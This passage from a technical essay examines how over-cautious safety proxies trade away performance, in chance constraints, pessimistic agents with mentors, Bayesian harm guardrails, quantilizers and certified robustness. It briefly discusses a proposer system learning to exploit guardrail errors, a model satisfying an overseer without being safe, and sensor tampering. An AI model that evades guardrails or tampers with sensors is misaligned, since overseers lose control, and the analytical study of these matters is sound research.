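The margin has to cover every possible noise distribution with that mean and variance. In one such distribution, the noise is 4.36 with 5% probability and −0.23 otherwise. At an average load of 5.64, this noise brings the line exactly to its limit 5% of the time, so no smaller margin would be safe for every distribution.

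Whether the last rule is over-cautious therefore depends on what the operator knows about the noise. If the noise is known to be normal, the rule unnecessarily rejects every average load between 5.64 and 8.36, a performance gap of 2.72. If the operator knows only the mean and variance, those rejections are needed to guarantee that the requirement is met. Using the margin of 1.645 without knowing the shape of the noise distribution could lead to overloads up to about 27% of the time, a serious leak.

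### A measured loss

Nemirovski and Shapiro also tested their Chernoff-type method, which they call the Bernstein approximation, on a problem that is hard to solve exactly. They divided one dollar between cash and 64 risky assets, and looked for the highest profit the portfolio would reach with a probability of at least 95%. The method guaranteed a profit of 5.86 cents with that probability. In 10,000 simulations, the portfolio fell short of this profit only 0.2% of the time, far less than the 5% allowed.

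They then loosened the rule by setting the allowed risk to 30%, and used simulation to check that the real risk of the resulting portfolio stayed below 5%. This raised the guaranteed profit to 6.89 cents. A separate calculation showed, with 99.9% confidence, that no portfolio could guarantee more than 7.99 cents. The original method had therefore given up between 15% and 27% of the best achievable profit. A rule that allowed no risk would have kept everything in cash and earned nothing.

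Loosening the rule works only if someone can measure the real risk. When the permitted risk is 0.1%, it may take more than 100,000 simulations to confirm that a single portfolio is acceptable. The unadjusted method needs no such test, and it still guaranteed 4.45 cents at that risk level. The over-caution is therefore hardest to remove when the permitted risk is lowest, which is also when a planner would most want a proof.

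### How caution compounds

Suppose the operator has ten power lines and wants at most a 5% chance that *any* of them exceeds its limit. The usual method gives each line a tenth of the risk. The chance that at least one line exceeds its limit is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so ten risks of 0.5% give a combined risk of at most 5%. But the margin for each line rises from 1.645 to 2.576, and its highest allowed average load falls from 8.36 to 7.42. Over ten lines, the operator loses 9.3 units of average load, which is more than a single line is allowed to carry on average.

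How much of this increase is over-caution depends on whether the lines fail together. If their noise is independent, the exact margin is 2.568, so splitting the risk adds almost nothing to it. If a single cause, such as a heatwave, pushes all ten loads up by the same amount, either all the lines fail or none does. A margin of 1.645 would then be enough, and the whole increase is over-caution, because the sum counts one shared failure ten times.

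Combining approximations also makes the over-caution worse. If the operator splits the risk and then uses the bound based only on mean and variance, the margin for each line becomes √199, or about 14.1. This is more than the limit, so the rule excludes even an average load of zero. Each step is safe and easy to defend, but together they prevent the operator from using the lines at all.

Knowing how the failures are related can reduce this loss. *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard, 2019) uses the correlations between normally distributed disturbances to rewrite them as independent ones. In both control problems tested, this method was less conservative than splitting the risk.

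### Buying back what was lost

In all these cases, over-caution comes from discarding information, such as the fact that two numbers are equal, the shape of a curve, or the way that failures coincide. A designer who has this information can often restore it. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that even a little information can allow a much smaller safety margin. Suppose the noise on a line is the sum of 100 disturbances, each between −1 and 1. If the planner knows only these ranges, the margin must be 100, because all the disturbances could reach 1 together. If the planner also knows that the disturbances are independent and average zero, a margin of 24.5 keeps the risk that the noise exceeds it to at most 5%. For a fixed risk, the ratio between the two margins grows with the square root of the number of disturbances.

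The added information has to be true, because although a better model of the world removes over-caution, a wrong one replaces it with leaks. If the 100 disturbances actually rise and fall together, all reaching 1 half the time and −1 the other half, a margin of 24.5 leads to failure half the time.

Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018) point out in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* that bounds based on quantities like the mean and variance stay conservative however many observations a planner collects, because these bounds don't use the rest of the distribution. Chen and colleagues instead consider all distributions close to the observed data. They also show that conditional value at risk and risk-splitting can each give much worse plans than an exact solution of their problem, and that neither is always better than the other.

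Sometimes the planner has the information but lacks the computing power to use it. The exact method of Chen and colleagues must search over yes-or-no choices, which can become very slow on large problems. *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs* (Cao and Zavala, 2020) replaces the step with an S-shaped curve. Fitting the curve more closely to the step can make the over-caution arbitrarily small, but it also makes the calculation numerically unstable. The curve is also not convex, so a solver may settle on a plan that is only the best among similar ones.

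### What has to be written down first

All these guarantees depend on an exact statement of the intended property. Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that "failure" is hard to define for critical software, especially without a formal specification. They chose errors they could read directly from the code, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a list. As with Schwartzbach's type checker, the proof covers only the listed errors, so a flight-control program that steers the aircraft in the wrong direction could still pass.

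The proofs also rely on a description of the system's environment. Astrée's users supply the ranges of some sensor readings, and a proof may no longer hold if a reading falls outside its range. A chance constraint needs a formula for the loss, a limit on that loss, a tolerable risk of exceeding the limit, and at least some knowledge of the uncertainty.

Parts of AI safety meet these conditions. Researchers can define exactly what it means for a small change to an image not to alter a network's answer, and they use interval bounds to prove that the answer stays the same. But nobody has an equally exact definition of deception or of real help towards a biological weapon, so these methods can't prove that a proxy rules them out or measure the over-caution it causes.

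## Theorems about agents that assume the worst

Program analysis and chance constraints both begin with a written definition of failure. Several theorems about AI agents, which are programs that repeatedly observe their surroundings and act, are attempts to do without one. The agents in most of these theorems don't know how the world works, and treat an action as dangerous if it would be dangerous under at least one plausible theory. They use *pessimism*, which means choosing actions by the worst value that their remaining uncertainty allows. "No plausible theory predicts disaster" is a stricter proxy for "no disaster will follow". Each theorem gives some protection under certain assumptions, but the agent is less useful, needs human help, or both.

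### The worst case among plausible worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised reinforcement learner, an agent that learns which actions earn reward. It starts with a list of world-models, each of which gives the probability of the next observation and reward given any history. The agent weights each model by the probability it assigns to that model being true, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

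An ordinary Bayesian agent would average over all the models. The pessimistic agent ranks them by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a number β (beta), such as 0.95. It then picks the plan π with the best worst case among those models:

max over π of [ min over models ν in the set of V(π, ν) ],

where V(π, ν) is the reward that plan π would earn on average if model ν were true, with later rewards counting for less.

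Suppose that a delivery robot can take its usual route, worth 0.6 under every model, or a new one. The new route is worth 1 under model A, which has a weight of 90%, and 0.9 under model B, which has a weight of 7%. Under model C, which has a weight of 3%, the robot falls into a canal and the new route is worth 0. If β is 0.95, the set contains only A and B, so the new route is worth at least 0.9 and the robot takes it. If β is 0.98, the set also includes C, so the worst case drops to 0 and the robot keeps to its usual route, even though the new one is worth 0.963 on average. If A is true, the extra pessimism makes each trip worth 0.4 less.

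### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

The main safety theorem covers events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, such as a toxic gas leak from a plant the agent runs. Suppose the true world-model has a twin that agrees with it until E happens, then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour either, and the ratio of the twin's weight to the true model's weight stays at its starting value, c.

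If β is close enough to 1, the twin is always in the set. The worst-case value of causing E is then zero, so the agent prefers any action with a positive worst-case value. If there is none, it hands the decision to a *mentor*, which is a human or a policy already known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that

P(the agent itself ever causes E for the first time) ≤ (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the weight of the true model at the start. The bound depends on w because misleading evidence can lower the true model's weight, and the twin's along with it. But the chance that the weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100, and the same goes for any other fraction.

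To keep the probability of causing E below some small δ (delta), a designer sets β so that the right-hand side is at most δ. This can require extreme pessimism. If w is 1%, c is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1%, then β has to be 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, because the evidence from this period could greatly raise the true model's weight.

Unlike a list of forbidden errors, such as the one Astrée checks, the theorem doesn't require anyone to describe E to the agent or even think of it in advance. But the proof doesn't require E to be bad either, so it also applies to the first use of a safe new route or the first dose of a drug that works. The agent avoids catastrophes by avoiding novelty, so it is over-cautious when the novelty is harmless.

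The level of pessimism needed to rule out an event depends on c, the relative weight of the twin, and not on how harmful the event is. If the agent gives more weight to simpler models, an event that takes a long description has a small c and needs a β very close to 1. A given β might therefore rule out a simple, harmless novelty but give no protection against a complicated disaster.

### What the mentor restores

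A pessimistic agent left to itself would learn too little. The robot can only find out that model C is wrong about the canal by trying the new route, and it won't try that route while C is in the set. More data on the usual route doesn't help if all the models agree about that route, so the over-caution can last forever.

The mentor provides the missing exploration. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their current weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if that worst-case value is zero. If the mentor then takes the new route and comes back dry, that refutes C, and the robot can use the route itself.

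Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the mentor's or exceeds it, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. In one example where the agent does better, the mentor flips a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter also expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform people on many tasks, because people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real, but they argue this only informally.

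The performance gap, however, compares the agent with the best safe policy, which the theorem doesn't cover. If the mentor's performance is mediocre, the guaranteed level is mediocre too. The result also holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent will need to reach that level.

Later researchers pointed out another weakness in the result. It compares the agent and the mentor from whatever position the agent has already reached, so an agent that has ruined its prospects still meets the standard if the mentor could do no better from there.

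The proof assumes that the agent's list includes the true world-model and the twin for any event designers want to rule out. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a computer can run within some limit on time and memory. The guarantee doesn't cover events that take too much computation to recognise.

### When a single mistake is final

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often an agent has to ask. In their model, the pay-off at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through T steps is the product of the pay-offs:

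μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Most learning theory instead adds up pay-offs and requires only that the average mistake become small. That isn't enough when the chances of surviving each step are multiplied, because an agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* regret, defined as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

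The agent never sees the pay-offs, because in real life people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor what to do. It can apply an answer to similar situations under an assumption called local generalization, which is that the extra risk from copying what the mentor did in another situation is at most L times the distance between the two situations. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably good for a 3.1 mm spot.

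Even so, their first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the regret approaches 1 in some cases. In those cases, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause it.

The proof divides the possible situations into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a tiny risk, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, with L equal to 1. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections. About 900,000 steps fall in those sections, and the agent guesses wrong on about half of them. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so after 450,000 wrong guesses the chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. An agent allowed more questions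 would survive this case, but the proof can always divide the situations more finely.

The mentor in this worst case follows no pattern, but a real mentor usually does. The second theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. One measure of how hard a class is to learn is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. "Brake when the car ahead is closer than some distance" has a VC dimension of 1, because a single number determines every answer. If the VC dimension is finite and the situations that arise aren't concentrated on the hardest cases, both the regret and the proportion of steps on which the agent asks a question approach zero.

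The algorithm has two parts:

- It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. This limits the number of mistakes.
- It asks for help if the situation is unlike any in which the mentor, when asked, took the action that the agent is about to take. This limits the cost of each mistake.

Asking for help in an unfamiliar but harmless situation is again over-caution, but here the cost is the mentor's time.

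### Irreversible moves and the price of questions

An agent could avoid catastrophe perfectly and still be useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) adds ordinary rewards and lets actions have permanent effects. It illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. Trying either action risks low reward forever, while ignoring it risks missing the high reward.

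The solution has three steps. The first converts a learner that sees every correct answer into one that sees them only occasionally. The second makes this learner avoid catastrophe by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. The third is a proof that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this way also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any change to the algorithm. Intuitively, an agent that almost never makes a bad irreversible move stays in the kinds of situation the mentor would have reached.

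This guarantee closes the loophole in Cohen and Hutter's. The agent and the mentor start from the same place and each follow their own path, so an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has very large regret. The average regret per step and the proportion of steps on which the agent asks a question both approach zero.

They may approach it extremely slowly, though. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if n is 1 and 530,000 if n is 10, compared with about 100,000 and 720,000 for the 2024 algorithm. An agent that may ask for help on more than half of its steps doesn't save its supervisor much work, and describing what a robot's camera sees takes far more than ten numbers. These figures are upper limits, and an agent that started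 with a collection of recorded examples might need far fewer questions.

The agent also learns only from the mentor's answers, so it performs poorly if the mentor does. Plaut and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 result by Kosoy, in which the agent eventually earns the best achievable reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That would remove the performance gap in the long run, but the result assumes finitely many situations and finitely many hypotheses about the world.

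### A guardrail based on the most cautious plausible theory

A pessimistic agent combines caution with the pursuit of reward. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assign the two to separate systems. One system proposes actions, and a guardrail estimates each action's probability of harm and rejects any action whose estimate is above a limit C.

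The researchers compare the guardrail to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If most members expect no harm and the one who is right expects some, a vote gives the wrong answer. The committee's highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct one, so a guardrail that uses it never underestimates the risk.

In practice some theories are far less plausible than others, and the guardrail would reject almost everything if it used all of them. It therefore ranks the theories by probability and includes a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it, where α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1.

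Suppose four theories have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and the chance of harm from some action under each is 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%, respectively. The limit C is 10%.

- If α is 0.1, only the first two theories count. The highest estimate is 5%, and the guardrail accepts the action.
- If α is 0.05, the third theory counts too. The estimate rises to 20%, and the guardrail rejects the action.
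- If α is 0.01, all four count, and the estimate is 90%.

An average over the four theories, weighted by their probabilities, gives 5.5%, so a guardrail that used the average would accept the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those that count. The highest risk estimate from those theories is then never below the real risk. A smaller α makes this guarantee more reliable, but also brings in more theories that wrongly predict harm.

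The proof works even if earlier actions influence later observations. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, the guardrail can use a simpler rule that relies only on the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. After enough data, this theory's estimate of harm is at least as high as the true one, but the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

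### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten random yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. The reward is the number of those features the arm has, plus random noise, so the agent learns something about the other arms from every pull. If a reward exceeds a set threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent prefers arms that it expects to give high rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion. This imitates a business whose profits conflict with safety.

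Each episode lasted at most 25 pulls and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes at different values of C. For comparison, they included a guardrail that was given the true theory.

| Guardrail's estimate of harm | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the true theory (cheating) | near zero if C is small, many if C is 10% | the standard for comparison |
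| Average over all theories | none if C is small, many if C is larger | generally below cheating |
| Highest among plausible theories, α near 1 | many | higher at first, but early deaths reduce it if C is 10% |
| Highest among plausible theories, α near 0 | few | low, because the guardrail rejects almost every arm |
| From the theory with the highest probability × harm | few | low |

Even the cheating guardrail had many deaths when C was 10%, since a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of an explosion. Over-caution is the difference between a guardrail and the cheating one at the same limit. It was severe when α was near 0, and raising C made little difference there because the estimates were usually well above the true risk.

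Intermediate values of α gave results close to those of the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the experiment doesn't show that consulting the most cautious plausible theory offers a better tradeoff than averaging. The advantage of the cautious rule is the guarantee its theorem provides. But with 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at first, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and at that value the guardrail would probably reject almost everything.

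Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm, using an agent that chose arms at random without any guardrail. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem promises. But that average is misleading because the guardrail was too cautious mostly about safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, where caution mattered most, the guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

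The researchers put limiting over-caution first on their list of open problems. They note that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Cohen and Hutter's twin models are such theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

Some of this suspicion is useful. Suppose one theory predicts harm itself and another predicts only what the sensors record as harm. As long as the sensors work, the evidence can't distinguish them. A guardrail with a small α keeps both theories, so it can reject an action that would disable the sensors, provided the first theory counts such tampering as harmful.

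### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit harm without a theory of the world's dangers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an AI system told to make money on the stock market. If nobody has told the system that market crashes are bad, it may cause one whenever that would make the most money.

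A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution of actions that designers trust, such as the trades human professionals make. It ranks these actions by how well they meet the stated goal and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 0.01, it picks from the top 1%.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops the actions outside the top fraction and scales up the rest by 1/q, so for every action

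Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which can be any number that is not negative. Then

expected cost under the quantilizer = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

The designer does not need to know what the hidden cost is. The quantilizer also makes the best use of the permitted risk. If a strategy gives some action a probability above D(a)/q, a hidden cost that falls on that action alone breaks the limit. The best strategy therefore gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

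Suppose traders' plans earn profits spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and one plan in a million also causes a crash that does $1 billion of damage. The expected damage from copying a random trader is then $1,000.

| q | Average profit | Highest possible expected damage | Guaranteed net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $1,000 | $49,000 |
| 0.5 | $75,000 | $2,000 | $73,000 |
| 0.1 | $95,000 | $10,000 | $85,000 |
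| 0.01 | $99,500 | $100,000 | −$500 |
| 0.001 | $99,950 | $1,000,000 | −$900,050 |

When q is 1, the quantilizer only imitates the traders, so it is as safe as they are and no better at making money. As q shrinks, it approaches a system that takes the most profitable plan, and the guarantee becomes useless. In this example, a q of about 0.14 gives the best guaranteed result. To find that value, the designer has to know roughly how much damage the traders do.

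The over-caution is easy to miss here because profits level off near the top. Suppose instead that one plan in a million is safe and earns $1 billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it at most once in 10,000 tries. It never picks a plan that no trader would consider, however good. One critic objected that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimiser whose choice must fit in log₂(1/q) bits, which is fewer than seven when q is 0.01. This limit is severe for problems that people can't already solve with reasonable luck.

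Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If a quantilizer with q at 1/8 makes two separate choices, a particular pair of actions can become 64 times as likely as in the base distribution, and each further choice can multiply that factor by 8. If the hidden costs of separate decisions add up, the total still stays within 1/q times the base cost, but the costs may instead depend on how the decisions combine. In one thought experiment, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and later runs them as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but the sequence could encode a dangerous AI system. A designer can avoid the problem by quantilizing whole sequences of actions, which limits the factor to 1/q for the entire sequence. However, the quantilizer can then improve on ordinary behaviour only slightly at each step.

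Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on the kind of error in the stated goal. The guarantee holds if the goal leaves out only harms. If the goal also leaves out benefits of unlimited size, large hidden benefits in the demonstrations can offset large hidden harms. The quantilizer may then keep the harms and lose the benefits, so pure imitation has the better guarantee.

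Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed goals, using recordings of people playing. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, though the real aim was to travel. A system trained to earn as many points as possible leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than such systems on all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task for which the theorem gives a guarantee. The quantilizers tested were neural networks trained on a limited number of recordings, so they only approximated true quantilizers.

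### The truth, a mentor and enough computing power

Both Bayesian results fail if the true theory isn't on the list at the start. A longer list is more likely to include it, but causes more over-caution. With a million equally likely theories instead of the slot machine's 1,024, Bengio and colleagues' α has to be about a thousand times smaller for the same guarantee, so the guardrail must take far less plausible warnings into account. The algorithms that ask for help need no list of world-models, but the mentor's policy must belong to a class that the agent knows in advance. They also need a perfect test of whether a situation is familiar, which nobody knows how to build.

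A quantilizer doesn't need a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, but its base distribution, which plays the mentor's role, must already be fairly safe. Safe mentors exist for driving and much of medicine, but they may not exist for tasks no person has done, where a more capable system would be most valuable. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

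Cohen and Hutter's mentor only has to act safely, which is a little less than some other schemes require. A supervisor who watches an agent and steps in has to recognise danger in its plans, and may miss it if the plans are more complicated than anything a person would try.

Only the simplest versions of these agents can feasibly be computed exactly. Cohen and Hutter's agent has to weigh every world-model that fits within its computing limits. The 2024 ask-for-help algorithm avoids Bayesian calculations but keeps a weight for each policy on a list with up to (41/ε)^d entries, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the permitted error in matching the mentor's policy. If d is 10 and ε is 0.001, the list can contain up to about 10^46 policies.

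Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the probabilities. The network's errors could make a dangerous action look safe, however, and the system that proposes actions might learn to find those errors. To build a pessimistic agent that can run in practice, researchers use rougher substitutes, such as a few separately trained reward models in place of all plausible worlds. The theorems don't cover these substitutes, so only experiments can show how much safety they provide and how much reward the agent gives up.

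## Experiments on neural networks with proven robustness

Image classifiers are the best-measured case of a stricter proxy, because researchers can state the intended property exactly. These classifiers are neural networks that score every possible label and answer with the highest-scoring one. Someone who knows the network can often make it answer wrongly by using an *adversarial example*, an image changed too slightly for a person to notice. The intended property is that no small change to an image turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

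Let x be an image with correct label y, and let ε be the largest change allowed to any one colour value. The network is *robust* at x if

for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every position i, the highest score still belongs to y.

Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 8/255 means each value can change by up to 8.

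### Why exact checking takes too long

Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a tiny network sees two pixels, x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, and ε is 0.1. It has two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Its *margin*, the correct label's score minus the other label's score, is h₁ − h₂ − 0.1. On the original image h₁ is 0.5 and h₂ is 0.1, so the margin is 0.3 and the answer is correct. The network is robust here if the margin stays above zero for every x₁ from 0.7 to 0.9 and every x₂ from 0.2 to 0.4.

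The first neuron's sum is always positive, but the second neuron's sum can have either sign, so an exact check covers both cases. If the second sum is positive, the margin simplifies to 0.9 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. Otherwise the margin is x₁ − x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.3. Both are above zero, so the network is robust at this image.

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases to check, so n of them can make 2ⁿ cases. Thirty can make more than a billion, and real networks have far more than thirty. Good verifiers rule out many cases at once, but probably no method is always fast. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, cites a 2017 proof that the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. An adversarial example is therefore quick to confirm once found, but every known method of finding one or ruling one out can take exponentially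 long.

### Carrying intervals through the network

The cheapest sound substitute is *interval bound propagation*, which applies the interval arithmetic of program analysers to one layer after another. In the example it goes as follows:

- The pixels lie in [0.7, 0.9] and [0.2, 0.4].
- The first neuron's sum lies in [0.3, 0.7], and ReLU leaves it unchanged.
- The second neuron's sum lies in [−0.1, 0.3], and ReLU raises the lower limit, giving [0, 0.3].
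- The margin lies in [0.3 − 0.3 − 0.1, 0.7 − 0 − 0.1], which is [−0.1, 0.6].

The stricter proxy requires the calculated lower limit of the margin to be above zero. Here it is −0.1, so the proof fails, although the real margin never drops below 0.1. The limit is too low because the interval calculation combines the first neuron's lowest value, which occurs when x₁ is 0.7, with the second neuron's highest value, which occurs when x₁ is 0.9, and x₁ can't be both. With ε at 0.05, the same calculation gives a margin of at least 0.1 and the proof succeeds.

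More layers can make this worse. Interval bound propagation encloses each layer's possible outputs in a new box, and the bounds for the next layer must cover every corner of that box, including corners that no image can reach. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes the looseness of interval bounds on trained networks to this "wrapping effect".

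### Training on the bound

Intervals prove very little about networks trained in the ordinary way. Researchers therefore train networks for which the intervals work, a method called *certified training*. Training lowers a number called the loss, which for two labels is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). Three kinds of training put different margins into this formula:

| Training | Margin used in the example | Loss |
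|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3, on the original image | 0.554 |
| Adversarial | the lowest that an attack finds, at best 0.1 | at most 0.644 |
| Certified | −0.1, the lower limit from the intervals | 0.744 |

The true worst-case loss is 0.644. Adversarial training estimates this loss using an attack, which may miss the worst image, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. Certified training instead uses an upper bound on the loss, and if training lowers that bound far enough, the proof of robustness succeeds.

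However, training also pushes down the part of the bound that comes from loose intervals. The width of a neuron's interval is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight, so training favours small weights even where larger ones would help the network recognise things. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) say in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* that this severely limits the network's effective capacity and its accuracy on unaltered images.

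The best current methods therefore mix the last two rows of the table. One of them uses the margin (1 − α) × (margin under attack) + α × (interval limit), where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.25, the example gives 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × (−0.1) = 0.05. The mixture is no longer a sound bound, but it doesn't need to be, because a separate sound verifier checks the finished network. Training against a checker was a serious worry with Hubinger's overseer, because a model might learn to satisfy the overseer without being safe. This can't happen with a correct proof of robustness, because any network that passes at an image is robust at that image.

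### What the proofs cost

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. A "teacher" network went through adversarial training, while a "student" with the same architecture went through certified training and also learned to imitate the teacher's internal representation of each image. *Standard accuracy* is the share of unaltered images that a network labels correctly. *Accuracy under attack* is the share it still labels correctly after AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, has altered them. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which the label is correct and provably stays the same under every allowed change to the image.

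| ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Under attack | Certified (first 500 test images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

At 8/255, the student has proofs for more than a third of the images and the teacher has none. In exchange, the student's accuracy on unaltered photographs is 23 percentage points lower. At 2/255, the accuracy gap is about 7 points.

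These differences don't exactly measure the performance gap, because nobody knows how robust the teacher is. If it is nearly as robust as the attacks suggest, the student is worse in every way except that people can prove things about it. If the teacher is much less robust, the student gained real protection in exchange for part of the 23 points.

The loss of accuracy also depends heavily on the task. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a similar comparison on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With ε at 0.1, the teacher labelled 99.47% of unaltered images correctly and the student 99.25%, with proofs of robustness for 98.53%. The student's accuracy was only 0.22 percentage points lower, perhaps because the digits are so easy to tell apart.

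The loss of accuracy also depends on the proxy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 40.39% and a standard accuracy of 54.84% for SortNet, whose architecture limits how quickly its outputs can change. Their own student, a ReLU network trained with intervals, reached a certified accuracy of 35.84% and a standard accuracy of 53.69%. So some of the loss at 8/255 comes from using intervals on ReLU networks rather than from requiring a proof. At 2/255, SortNet is well behind the student on both measures.

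### Bracketing the true value

A successful attack shows that the network isn't robust at an image, and a successful proof shows that it is. On any one set of images, therefore,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

De Palma trained student networks at 8/255 six times and checked them on the whole test set. On average, 35.05% of images had a proof and 36.40% survived the attacks. The true share of robust images lies between these figures, so at most about 1.4% of test images are robust but unproven. Most of the over-caution is now in the training, where it lowers standard accuracy, rather than in the verifier.

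Both ends of the bracket have to come from the same images, but the certified figures in the first table cover only 500 of them. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection, De Palma's student has a certified accuracy of 32.6% on the first 500 images and an accuracy under attack of 32.30% on the full set. The certified figure is higher only because the first 500 images happen to be easier.

For the teacher at 8/255, the bracket runs from about 0% to 41.62%. The 0% means the verifier found no proof within its limit of 600 seconds per image, which is not evidence that the teacher is fragile. Adversarial training does nothing to keep the bounds narrow, so the verifier has too many cases to work through. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) call a robust image without a proof a false negative, and note that the result is inconclusive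 when an approximate verifier fails to find a proof.

In Melis and colleagues' experiments, the teacher network, a digit classifier, withstood attack on 98.97% of images, but the verifier could not prove it robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image.

The upper end of the bracket isn't a safe estimate either. Brau and colleagues note that many defences looked strong until someone tried a better attack. So the teacher could be more robust than the student or much less robust, and De Palma's figures aren't enough to determine which.

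More computation can recover robust images that a fast proxy rejects, without weakening the guarantee. Maleki and colleagues run a fast method first and use slower ones only for the comparisons between labels that it leaves undecided. On a small digit-recognition network, this proved as much as using the slowest method throughout and took up to 86% less time.

### Why looser bounds often train better

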